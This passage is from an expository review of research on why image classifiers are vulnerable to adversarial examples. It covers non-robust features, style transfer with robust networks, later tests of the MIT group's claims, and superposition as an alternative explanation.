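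Moayeri and colleagues also found, contrary to Gilmer and Hendrycks, that relying on a spurious correlation can make a model more resistant to attack if the correlation still holds in the test data. A green background is a superficial clue for "frog", but it covers much of the picture and a tiny perturbation cannot turn it blue. The clue is missing from a photograph of a frog on a road. A superficial feature can therefore be robust in the MIT group's sense and still fail in a new setting. Adversarial vulnerability and failure under natural shift overlap, but a model's performance on one is a poor guide to its performance on the other. The general principle about superficial correlations is also not enough to predict which of them a small perturbation can reverse.

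Adversarial robustness doesn't always conflict with robustness to natural shift. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, a 2025 study, adversarial training helped audio models trained on recordings aimed at individual birds perform better on recordings from microphones left running in the field. The result concerns sound and one kind of shift, so it doesn't overturn the findings on ImageNet.

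The broader problem persists in larger and newer models. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested models that answer questions about images. Shifting the picture changed one small model's answer on 16.8% of images in at least one trial. At least one of the changes they tried, which also included rotation, rescaling and added text, changed its answer on 37.6% of images. Larger models in their tests were more accurate but no more stable.

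Engstrom and colleagues agreed in 2019 that models should withstand far more than small perturbations, and suggested that a wider set of changes would expose more non-robust features. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applies this idea to training. It keeps the worst-case principle of adversarial training but replaces the small perturbation with a learned model of natural variation, which can add snow or haze to a photograph. On images of street signs, classifiers trained this way handled such conditions better than the baseline. Someone must decide in advance which variation matters and supply examples of it, so the method does not protect a model against changes that nobody thought to include.

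## Nakano on style transfer with robust models

*Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer* (Nakano, 2019) applies robust models to a task with no attacker, making a photograph look like a painting. Reiichiro Nakano found that a robust ResNet-50 does this far better than a standard one. He had hoped that robustness would also explain why VGG, an older family of networks, had always been good at the task, but he came to doubt that it did.

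### How style transfer works

Neural style transfer combines two pictures, such as a photograph of a riverfront and Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, into one with the layout of the photograph and the colours and brushwork of the painting. *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) introduced the method, which uses a network already trained to classify images. The network's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent changes the pixels of the new picture to reduce two losses.

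The content loss is the squared difference between the network's activations for the new picture and for the photograph, usually in one fairly deep layer. The style loss compares the new picture with the painting through Gram matrices. If F_ik is the activation of filter i at position k in a layer, the entries of that layer's Gram matrix are

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

An entry is large if filters i and j respond strongly in the same places. The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix records colours and textures but not where they occur. Gatys and colleagues used one content layer and five style layers of VGG-19, a 19-layer network.

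The procedure resembles the one used to construct D_R and D_NR, where the robust network produced more recognisable objects than the standard one. That result already gave some reason to expect robust networks to be better at style transfer.

### Why VGG?

Style transfer worked well with VGG networks and poorly with ResNets, although ResNets are better classifiers. In a Reddit thread started by the pseudonymous writer gwern, practitioners variously attributed this to VGG's many spare parameters, its several large fully connected layers at the end, and its lack of batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each batch of images. In *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Nikulin and Novak (2016) had blamed the poor results of two other networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, on their first layers, whose large filters move several pixels at a time and lose fine detail. VGG's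 filters are small and move one pixel at a time.

Nakano's idea came from the MIT group's transfer plot, in which VGG learned the least from a ResNet-50's non-robust features. If VGG captures fewer of these features, matching its activations should depend more on patterns that people can see, so the style-transfer images should look better.

As Nakano noted, the plot covers only the non-robust features that a ResNet-50 uses, and VGG might rely on others. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They tested how well attacks transfer between 18 ImageNet networks and found that adversarial examples made for VGG networks transferred better than those made for any other family. Transfer could also be one-sided. For example, attacks on VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but attacks on Inception-v2 did not transfer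 well to VGG. If transfer comes from shared features, as the MIT group argued, VGG must use many non-robust features that other networks also use.

Nakano also had to account for work by Mordvintsev and colleagues, who had obtained good results from other architectures without adversarial training. They optimised the picture's frequencies instead of its pixels, and shifted, rotated and rescaled the picture before passing it through the network. Nakano suggested that these transformations weaken non-robust features and force the optimisation to use robust ones. But in the 2026 augmentation test by Crawford and colleagues, similar transformations mostly disabled bugs. The transformations in style transfer may therefore remove bugs more than useful fragile patterns, although Crawford and colleagues' network had been trained with the transformations used in the test.

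### The experiment

Nakano compared a standard ResNet-50, a robust ResNet-50 that the MIT group had released, and a standard VGG-19. The two ResNets ran the same code with different weights. For both, the style loss used the outputs of the four main stages, and the content loss used one of those outputs. He tried a small grid of settings for each image and picked each network's best result by hand.

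The robust ResNet's pictures were much better than the standard ResNet's and at first glance looked about as good as VGG-19's. On closer inspection they were noisier and had artifacts, which were more obvious when the optimisation started from random noise instead of the photograph. Nakano thought these might be checkerboard patterns, which can arise when a filter's width is not a multiple of the distance it moves at each step. They might also come from max pooling, which shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest activation in each small area. He had replaced max pooling with averaging in VGG-19, as Gatys and colleagues had done, but not in the ResNets, so the comparison with VGG-19 was not quite even.

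Choosing the best image for each network is reasonable when different networks need different settings. But Nakano knew which network had made each image, had a hypothesis about which should produce better results, and used no independent raters or numerical score. This matters little for the comparison between the two ResNets, because the difference is large and readers could see it in the published examples, but it matters more for the comparison between the robust ResNet and VGG-19, whose results were close.

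Two later papers found similar improvements. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the paper's own form of adversarial training was better at style transfer than a normally trained one. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) used a different style-transfer algorithm and reports sharper edges and fewer distortions with a robust AlexNet. Both papers rely on example pictures as evidence, which makes the effect more credible but doesn't measure its size.

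### The problem of AlexNet

If VGG's success came from robustness, VGG should be more robust than other normally trained networks. Nakano found papers in which it was slightly more robust than ResNets, but AlexNet was more robust still, and AlexNet had a reputation for poor style transfer. One of his sources was Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. They tested normally trained ImageNet networks with a 20-step PGD attack under the L-infinity norm, and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five:

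| Network | Clean top-five accuracy | Top-five accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.07% | 39.12% |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.97% | 34.75% |
| VGG-19 | 90.88% | 34.19% |
| ResNet-18 | 88.65% | 31.07% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 91.84% | 24.49% |

VGG-19 is only three points ahead of ResNet-18, which seems too little to explain such a difference in the pictures. DenseNet-121 is slightly ahead of VGG-19, yet DenseNets also do badly at style transfer.

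Nakano concluded that VGG remained a mystery. He suggested that adversarial robustness may be sufficient for good style transfer but not necessary, and that it might hide the real reason other networks fail.

### From robust networks to robust layers

In their reply to Nakano, Engstrom and colleagues reported that style transfer did work with AlexNet when they used only its early layers, although checkerboard patterns appeared. This removed the apparent counterexample but left the small differences in robustness unexplained.

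They then computed the two losses with different networks. A standard ResNet worked well for the content loss, and only the choice of style network had much effect. *How Much Deep Learning does Neural Style Transfer Really Need?* (Du, 2020) helps explain this. When the optimisation starts from the photograph, as it usually does, removing the content loss has no visible effect. The photograph already supplies the content, so a poor content network can do little harm.

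The style loss mainly uses a network's early layers, whereas accuracy under attack depends on the whole network. Engstrom and colleagues therefore measured the robustness of each layer f separately:

R(f) = E[ max over x′ of ‖f(x′) − f(x₁)‖ ] ÷ E[ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ]

Here x₁ and x₂ are random images, and x′ is any image within a small distance of x₁. The numerator is how far an attacker can move the layer's output, and the denominator is the typical distance between the outputs for two random images. If an attacker can move the output by 2 and the outputs for two random images are typically 10 apart, R(f) is 0.2. A lower value means a more robust layer.

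By this measure, the first few layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet-50. When the style loss used a single layer, the more robust layers again gave better results. Early layers of VGG and AlexNet transferred some style but later ones failed, while even the last layer of the robust ResNet worked.

The single-layer test is the better evidence because it compares layers within one network. But in VGG and AlexNet, other properties also change with depth. The robust ResNet shows that a late layer can work, but it doesn't show that VGG's late layers fail for lack of robustness. The authors also judged these pictures by eye. A weak attack would make R(f) look better than it is, as it would robust accuracy.

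### Residual connections

In *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) proposed a different explanation. They cited Nakano's experiment and the MIT reply, but pointed out that a VGG network with random weights, which has learned nothing, does style transfer about as well as a trained one. They therefore looked for the cause in the architecture.

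Du's tests mostly support the premise. VGG-19 worked almost as well when he replaced its trained weights with random values of +0.1 or −0.1. It worked visibly better than with random signs when he kept the signs of the trained weights but gave them all the same size, so training does contribute something.

Wang and colleagues blamed residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and give the ResNet its name. In a standard ResNet block the output is

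F_new = ReLU( r(F) + F )

where r is what the block computes and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. F has already passed through a ReLU, so it is never negative. A large activation therefore carries over to the next block unless r contains an equally large negative correction, and such a correction may create new peaks in other channels. With random weights, the peaks in networks with residual connections grew with depth, and the entropy of the activations fell. Entropy is high when activations are about equal and low when a few dominate.

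Peaks matter because the style loss squares its errors. If one Gram entry is 100 and another is 1, a 10% error in the first adds 100 to the loss, while missing the second completely adds only 1. The optimisation then copies a few dominant patterns of the painting and neglects the rest.

Wang and colleagues tested this by removing all the residual connections from a ResNet-50 with random weights, which greatly improved its pictures. Making the network more like VGG in other ways helped a little more. Putting the residual connections back into this VGG-like network undid the improvement. This is good evidence that residual connections harm style transfer in untrained networks, though trained networks could behave differently.

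They also found a remedy that leaves the network unchanged. Before computing the losses, they pass the activations through a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by the total, reducing the largest peaks. In a user study, 30 online workers judged each pair of pictures and chose the one that looked more like the style image. They preferred the smoothed version this often:

| Network | Trained weights | Random weights |
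|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 65.3% | 89.3% |
| Wide ResNet | 67.7% | 94.6% |
| VGG-19 | 51.7% | 55.7% |

Smoothing helped every network with shortcut connections but made no clear difference to VGG-19, whose results are within the margin of error of an even split. Workers also preferred the smoothed, trained ResNet-50 to an ordinary trained VGG-19 in 66.7% of comparisons. The workers' judgments are stronger evidence than hand-picked examples, but they covered only style, not how well the pictures kept their content.

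Wang and colleagues mention that multiplying the activations by a constant below 0.1 also worked, which fits neither explanation well. The constant cancels out of R(f), leaving it unchanged, and the peaks remain just as dominant relative to the other Gram entries. But a constant of 0.1 divides the content loss by 100 and the style loss by 10,000, so unless the loss weights are adjusted, content counts for 100 times more relative to style. Some of the benefit of smoothing may therefore come from a different balance between the losses, or from the way the optimiser handles smaller numbers.

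### Do the two explanations conflict?

These explanations conflict if each is taken to give the only cause. Nakano's two ResNets had the same residual connections, so the architecture cannot explain why one did so much better. The smoothed ResNet-50 had ordinary weights, so adversarial training is not necessary. Together these results support Nakano's suggestion that robustness is sufficient but not necessary, at least for ResNets.

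The two explanations could also describe parts of the same mechanism. Adversarial training penalises large responses to small changes, which might also flatten the peaks. Wang and colleagues' user study did not include an adversarially trained network. Measuring the entropy of a robust ResNet's activations would show whether its peaks are smaller. Measuring R(f) in a VGG with random weights would show whether its early layers are robust before any training. If they are, the MIT group's account of VGG could still hold, but it would be about stable layers rather than learned features.

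### Robust features and human perception

Part of Nakano's result nearly follows from the definition of robustness. If small changes to an image barely move a network's activations, then matching the activations of a very different image requires large changes, which people can see. The definition doesn't guarantee that these changes will look like the painting's brushwork, but they did, which is evidence that robust networks respond to patterns closer to those that people notice.

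The evidence mostly concerns colour and texture, since Gram matrices discard the spatial arrangement of a picture. It doesn't show that people and robust networks recognise a dog in the same way. The failure of the standard ResNet is also weak evidence for useful non-robust features. Style transfer involves no labels, so it can't show whether the features that spoil a picture are useful for classification or are just bugs.

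Good pictures are not a reliable sign that a network has humanlike features. Ilyas and colleagues had warned that making a model's explanations look more natural can hide patterns the model uses. Softmax smoothing, for example, makes a standard ResNet-50 produce convincing pictures, but the network classifies photographs exactly as before and remains just as easy to attack.

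## The authors' clarified claim and later tests of it

Engstrom and colleagues began their replies by clarifying their overall position, because they had learned from the comments that parts of the paper were unclear. They listed three conclusions they wanted readers to draw and two claims they had not intended to make, which they called "non-claims."

### The claim and its wording

In their reply, the authors mainly conclude that vulnerability "can arise" when an attacker reverses features that help to classify real images. They had used stronger language in the paper. In the introduction they called vulnerability "a direct result" of models' sensitivity to features that generalise well, in the abstract they attributed adversarial examples directly to non-robust features, and in the title they denied that these examples are bugs. Anyone who took this literally would think Nakkiran's non-transferring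 attack had refuted the paper, but the attack doesn't contradict the reply's more cautious wording.

In one of their non-claims, the authors said they did not mean that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They pointed out that several earlier papers had proved that overfitting or high dimension can cause adversarial examples. The title makes this misunderstanding easy, and the authors thanked Nakkiran for noticing that readers might naturally fall into it.

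The authors also said they were not claiming that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset. A dataset can contain useful but fragile patterns that a particular model never learns, and the authors acknowledged that only certain architectures may be able to learn them. In the paper they had again made a stronger claim, describing vulnerability in an appendix as "mainly a property of the dataset".

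They also wanted readers to conclude that a model may do well on standard image datasets without any information that people find meaningful. They called D_NR a perfect example. D_det would have been a safer one, since D_NR may also contain visible patterns. But the network trained on D_NR was about twice as accurate, which makes it the more dramatic example.

Their remaining conclusion is that no single ingredient of standard training is fully responsible for adversarial examples. The argument relies on D_R, but networks trained on that dataset turned out to have limited robustness. Even perfect robustness would refute only the claim that an ingredient makes networks vulnerable on every possible dataset. The ingredient could still make them more fragile on ordinary photographs, which is probably what most people who blame it have in mind. In tests by Galloway and colleagues, for example,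 VGG-19 was about ten percentage points less accurate under attack with batch normalisation than without it.

### The revision and the conference reviews

The authors promised to state explicitly in the paper what they were not claiming. The revised version has a footnote on possible other causes of adversarial examples. It also has two changes prompted by Goh's comments, one about leaked robust features in D_rand and one about features that combine a useful robust part with a useless fragile part. The authors also credit Nakkiran with the stricter transfer test. They kept the title and the strong sentence in the abstract, so a casual reader will miss most of the clarification.

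One of the three NeurIPS reviewers had complained that readers needed the appendices to understand the main text, and wanted the discussion of previous work and the algorithms for building the datasets to come earlier. The same reviewer questioned the statement that vulnerability isn't inherently tied to the standard training framework, arguing that some frameworks might be prone to producing non-robust features, which would make it a chicken-and-egg problem. Ilyas and colleagues concede much of this point in their second non-claim.

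This reviewer also tested the definition of a useful feature on two circles with the same centre, where each circle is one class. Neither coordinate of a point correlates with its class, because each circle extends equally far in opposite directions, but the distance from the centre predicts the class perfectly. This distance counts as a feature only because the definition allows any function of the input, which also admits the artificial features that Nakkiran objected to. If the radii are 1 and 2, the distance can be rescaled to equal −1 on the inner circle and 1 on the outer one. An attacker with an epsilon of 0.2 can then shift it by 0.4, which leaves a robust usefulness of 0.6. The reviewer didn't think the example threatened the paper's contributions, but suggested that the authors discuss it.

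Another reviewer asked whether the D_det result depends on the perturbation size, a reasonable question given Nakkiran's mixed results with other attack settings. After the authors responded, two reviewers raised their scores by one point and the third kept the original score. None of the three suggested that visible features might leak into D_rand, or that some adversarial examples might carry no useful features.

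### Existence, sufficiency and reliance

The paper and the replies often fail to distinguish three claims that need different evidence. The weakest claim is that useful non-robust features exist in standard datasets. D_det supports this well, especially together with the control that used a robust model. Yin and colleagues' high-pass photographs and Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel features also support it, and neither method depends on training a network on adversarial examples.

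A stronger claim is that non-robust features are sufficient for learning, so that a network can learn to classify photographs even when no other features in its training data help. D_det partly supports this. The paper concludes that non-robust features alone are enough for good generalisation, but on CIFAR-10 they would probably give only 44% to 63% accuracy, well below what ordinary training achieves.

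The most important claim for interpretability is that ordinarily trained models rely on non-robust features, meaning they would be less accurate on normal photographs without those features. Engstrom and colleagues used "reliance" more broadly, for World 2 in general, and "sensitivity" for World 1.

A simple example shows that a model can respond to a predictive pattern without needing it. Suppose a robust feature r is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a fragile feature n is 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, and a network answers "cat" when this score is positive:

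score = r + 3n

A cat has a score of 1.3. An attacker who can lower n by 0.5 brings the score down to −0.2, and the network classifies the cat as a dog. The feature n is useful, since it is sufficient by itself for perfect classification, and the attack works by reversing it. But if someone deleted n from every photograph, the score would be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the network would still make no mistakes. Attacks and the D_det experiment can therefore succeed even when the network's accuracy does not depend on fragile features.

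Engstrom and colleagues also offered D_det as evidence that networks rely on non-robust features, writing that networks can prefer them to robust ones "in natural settings". But in D_det the two kinds of feature point to different classes, and an adversarial attack has strengthened the non-robust ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about how networks treat natural images, although it shows that standard training has no strong tendency to ignore non-robust features when robust ones are available.

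### Networks that learn without labels

Li and colleagues tested the sufficiency claim by changing how networks learn. All the MIT group's experiments used supervised learning, in which a network sees each image with a label. Self-supervised methods train a network on a task that needs no labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of the same image. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, and in diffusion, to restore an image from a noisy version. Networks trained in these ways usually learn features that also work well for classification.

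Their usefulness score is the share of a method's usual accuracy that remains when the training images are rebuilt as in D_R or D_NR. With contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, the score was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.433 for the non-robust ones.

The gap was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. With the non-robust images, supervised learning kept 64.5% of its usual accuracy and diffusion kept 14.1%. With the robust images, supervised learning kept 88.0% and diffusion kept 86.1%.

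Li and colleagues compared non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark added to training images so that a network learns to connect it with a label. They argued that a feature can help a classifier in training without capturing anything true about the images.

The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a network that learned only a planted mark would do no better than guessing on photographs without it. The networks trained on D_det and D_NR did well on unaltered photographs, so what they learned must occur naturally in those photographs.

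The self-supervised networks could also have learned something despite their low scores. Guessing is right 0.5% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet if the classes are equally common. If diffusion normally gives 50% accuracy, then 0.141 of that is about 7%, which is many times better than guessing. The learning task may explain much of the remaining difference. A network can fill in the missing part of a D_NR image that looks like a truck mostly by using what it has learned about trucks. The faint dog pattern makes up very little of the picture, so learning it would hardly reduce the error. Learning the pattern helps much more when the network is trained to predict the label "dog".

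The same study contains a more serious challenge to the MIT group's account of transfer. Li and colleagues made adversarial examples for networks trained by each of the four methods and tested them on the other networks. Attacks transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3), but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. In another experiment, an attack that sharply increased a network's classification error had little effect on its error in the contrastive task, and vice versa.

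Changing the learning method had a large effect on transfer even though all the networks saw the same kinds of photographs, so the learning task evidently influences which of the available patterns a network picks up. This fits the authors' second non-claim, that data can contain useful features that not every model learns, better than the paper's description of vulnerability as mainly a property of the dataset. It also narrows the explanation of transfer. Different networks share non-robust features if they learn similar tasks from similar images.

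### Fragments of visible things

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon asked what the fragile patterns are. They distinguished artefacts of the dataset, which have nothing to do with visible objects, from small pieces of visible objects, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a few of a cat's whiskers. Such a piece could help identify the animal even though an attacker can easily fake or erase it, and it might look like noise when it appears alone in a perturbation.

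To tell these possibilities apart, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 images built like D_rand and D_det and tested them on images rebuilt like D_R. A network that had learned only artefacts should fail on these test images, while one that had learned pieces of visible objects should do better than chance, because an image with a visible dog also contains the dog's pieces.

They built several versions of the test set, using robust models trained at different perturbation sizes in the L2 norm. For the version marked "standard" they used a normally trained model, as in D_NR. The table gives the accuracy of four ResNet-50s:

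| Network | Original test set | Rebuilt, standard | Rebuilt, 1/16 | Rebuilt, 1/4 | Rebuilt, 1/2 | Rebuilt, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Adversarial training | 86.5% | 9.93% | 18.2% | 70.5% | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| Trained on D_rand-style images | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Trained on D_det-style images | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

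The D_rand-style network scored between 21% and 24% on the images rebuilt with robust models, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. But Goh's ten robust features reached 23.5% through leakage alone, so this result is weak evidence about fragments. The D_det-style network is a better test, because without fragments it should do worse than guessing. It scored 11.1% to 14.3%. The fragments probably help more than this small margin over guessing suggests, because the network had also learned misleading shapes.

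The test has a weakness, however, because rebuilding an image to match a robust model may add fragile patterns as well as visible ones. Adversarial training doesn't remove all sensitivity to small changes. If so, the D_det-style network could have recognised artefacts in the rebuilt images. Crawford and colleagues raised a similar problem in 2026 when they found that networks trained on D_R still learn non-robust features.

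The researchers ran the same tests on a version of the MIT group's nine-group ImageNet collection, and the D_det-style network scored between 21.8% and 25.4% on the rebuilt images. They gave the chance level as about 11.1%, which is right only if the groups are the same size. Dogs may dominate this collection, so the CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret.

In the table, the adversarially trained network scored 9.93% on the images rebuilt with a standard model, which is no better than guessing, while a separately trained standard network classified 58.3% of them correctly. So these images contain almost nothing that a robust network can use, which makes it more plausible that D_NR consists of fragile patterns, as Engstrom and colleagues assumed. This isn't proof, because a trace of a dog's shape could be too faint to change the robust network's answer and still be strong enough for a new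 network to learn from.

The top row is some of the most direct evidence about reliance. A normally trained network kept between 69% and 80% accuracy on images rebuilt with robust models trained at sizes from 1/16 to 1/2, compared with 94.1% on the originals. Its accuracy therefore doesn't come mainly from artefacts that disappear after rebuilding an image around its robust features. The loss of 14 to 25 points could reflect missing fragile patterns, but the rebuilt images also look unusual, and any network might do worse on them. The results also don't show that the network used whole shapes, because if fragments come with the shapes, it could have classified the rebuilt images from the fragments.

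This also affects the claim that models use patterns people cannot perceive. In the MIT group's experiments, a pattern counts as imperceptible because the perturbation that carries it is too small to notice. People may easily see the same pattern when it is part of a real dog. They may also be affected by changes they don't notice, and experiments on networks cannot show whether they are.

The three researchers also found that different networks share slightly robust features the most. The standard network was most accurate on images rebuilt with a robust model trained at a perturbation size of only 1/32. Targeted adversarial examples with an L2 norm of up to 2 rarely transferred when made for a standard ResNet-50, but transferred far better when made for a ResNet-50 trained to resist perturbations of about 1/16. The MIT group had attributed transfer to shared non-robust features. These results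 suggest that the most widely shared features are somewhat more robust than those that PGD normally finds in a standard network, and that many of the most fragile features are particular to one network.

### Superposition

A different line of research starts from how networks store information. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, and one can think of each concept it represents as a direction in 512-dimensional space. At most 512 directions can all be perpendicular to one another. If the layer represents more concepts than that, some of the directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

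Overlap causes interference. Let a_i be how strongly concept i is present in an image and v_i the direction of length 1 that represents it. When the network reads off concept j, it gets

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all i other than j

The second term is the interference from other concepts. It is usually small because only a few concepts are present in any one photograph, but an attacker can add a small amount of many concepts at once. If 100 concepts each have an overlap of 0.1 with "dog", raising each by 0.05 raises the reading for "dog" by 0.5.

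*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first connected superposition to adversarial examples. In a small artificial network, vulnerability roughly tracked the number of concepts per dimension. The researchers were reluctant to guess how much superposition matters in practice, and noted convincing explanations of adversarial examples that didn't involve it.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out what such an attack should look like. They used a task in which each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. A linear network squeezes the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes and then has to name the class. To push the answer from class j to class k, the best small perturbation changes each input in proportion to

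v_i · (w_k − w_j)

where v_i is the direction in which the network stores that input and w_j and w_k are the directions from which it reads the two classes.

Four classes in two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Let the directions for classes 1, 2, 3 and 4 point right, up, left and down. The network's score for class 1 is then the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3, and its score for class 2 is the evidence for class 2 minus the evidence for class 4. The formula tells an attacker who wants the answer "class 2" to change all four inputs by the same amount:

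| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Original score | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Score after the attack | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence, so the correct answer hasn't changed, but the network now outputs "class 2". The attacker raised the evidence for class 3 only because class 3 cancels class 1 inside the network. A network with four dimensions could keep the classes separate. An attacker with the same L2 budget of 0.2 would then do best to use it all on classes 1 and 2, which would bring their evidence to about 0.46 and 0.44, and the network would still classify the input correctly.

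PGD attacks on these small networks closely matched the formula's predictions. Stevinson and colleagues compared the actual and predicted perturbations by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random perturbations scored about zero. As separately trained networks arranged their classes more similarly, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Correlations in the data influence this arrangement, so networks trained on similar data tend to develop the same weaknesses.

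They also found the predicted structure in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and three other image collections, after adding a narrow layer just before the output to force the classes to overlap. It is less clear how much this explains about the networks used in the 2019 experiments. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers in its second-to-last layer, far more than it needs to keep ten CIFAR-10 classes apart. Superposition might still occur among the many smaller patterns inside the network, and Stevinson and colleagues report that ordinary regularisation can make a wide layer behave like a narrow one.

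Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, made a bolder argument. They trained small networks to compress 100 input features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In the networks they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training.

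Gorton and Lewis could test only one direction of this relationship in a real network, because they had no way to change its superposition directly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18s that other researchers had trained to resist ImageNet attacks of different sizes. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features, which should be harder when many features overlap. The activations of the more robust networks were easier to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign that adversarial training had reduced superposition, and said they could think of no other explanation.

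If, as the MIT group argues, adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, the network has fewer features left to represent, and its activations will be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct. The features would also overlap less, but as a side effect of dropping the non-robust ones rather than as the reason for the robustness.

Gorton and Lewis also had to explain why a network can learn from wrongly labelled adversarial examples. They suggested that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. In the four-class example, part of the perturbation adds real evidence for the target class, and a new network could learn from that part. The changes to classes 3 and 4 depend on how the attacked network arranged its directions, so a new network could learn nothing true about class 2 from them. Interference can explain why a perturbation has a large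 effect, but the accuracy on D_det must come from patterns that predict the class in real photographs.

### Two readings of the evidence

There is a good case for reading this record as favoring features. The D_det result is very hard to explain with bugs alone. Nakkiran needed ten extra networks and an additional loss term to produce perturbations with almost no useful features, whereas ordinary PGD at the usual perturbation sizes needs neither to produce perturbations with useful features. On this reading, bugs are real but mostly turn up when someone looks for them, and an explanation of a network based entirely on patterns meaningful to humans will probably miss something.

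Other researchers accept the D_det result but consider the account incomplete. Li and colleagues think making models robust will require changes to the training method as well as the data. Stevinson and colleagues object that explanations such as non-robust features make few quantitative predictions about what a successful perturbation will look like. They present superposition as an addition to these explanations. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, though they say their experiments don't show that it is the only one.

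Superposition is not necessary for vulnerability, as Stevinson and colleagues state. For example, a linear classifier that adds up Goh's 100 weak signals has a single output and stores nothing in overlapping directions, yet an attacker can reverse its answers by moving each signal by a quarter of its standard deviation. If photographs contain many such signals, a network that uses them would remain vulnerable even with a separate dimension for every concept it represents.
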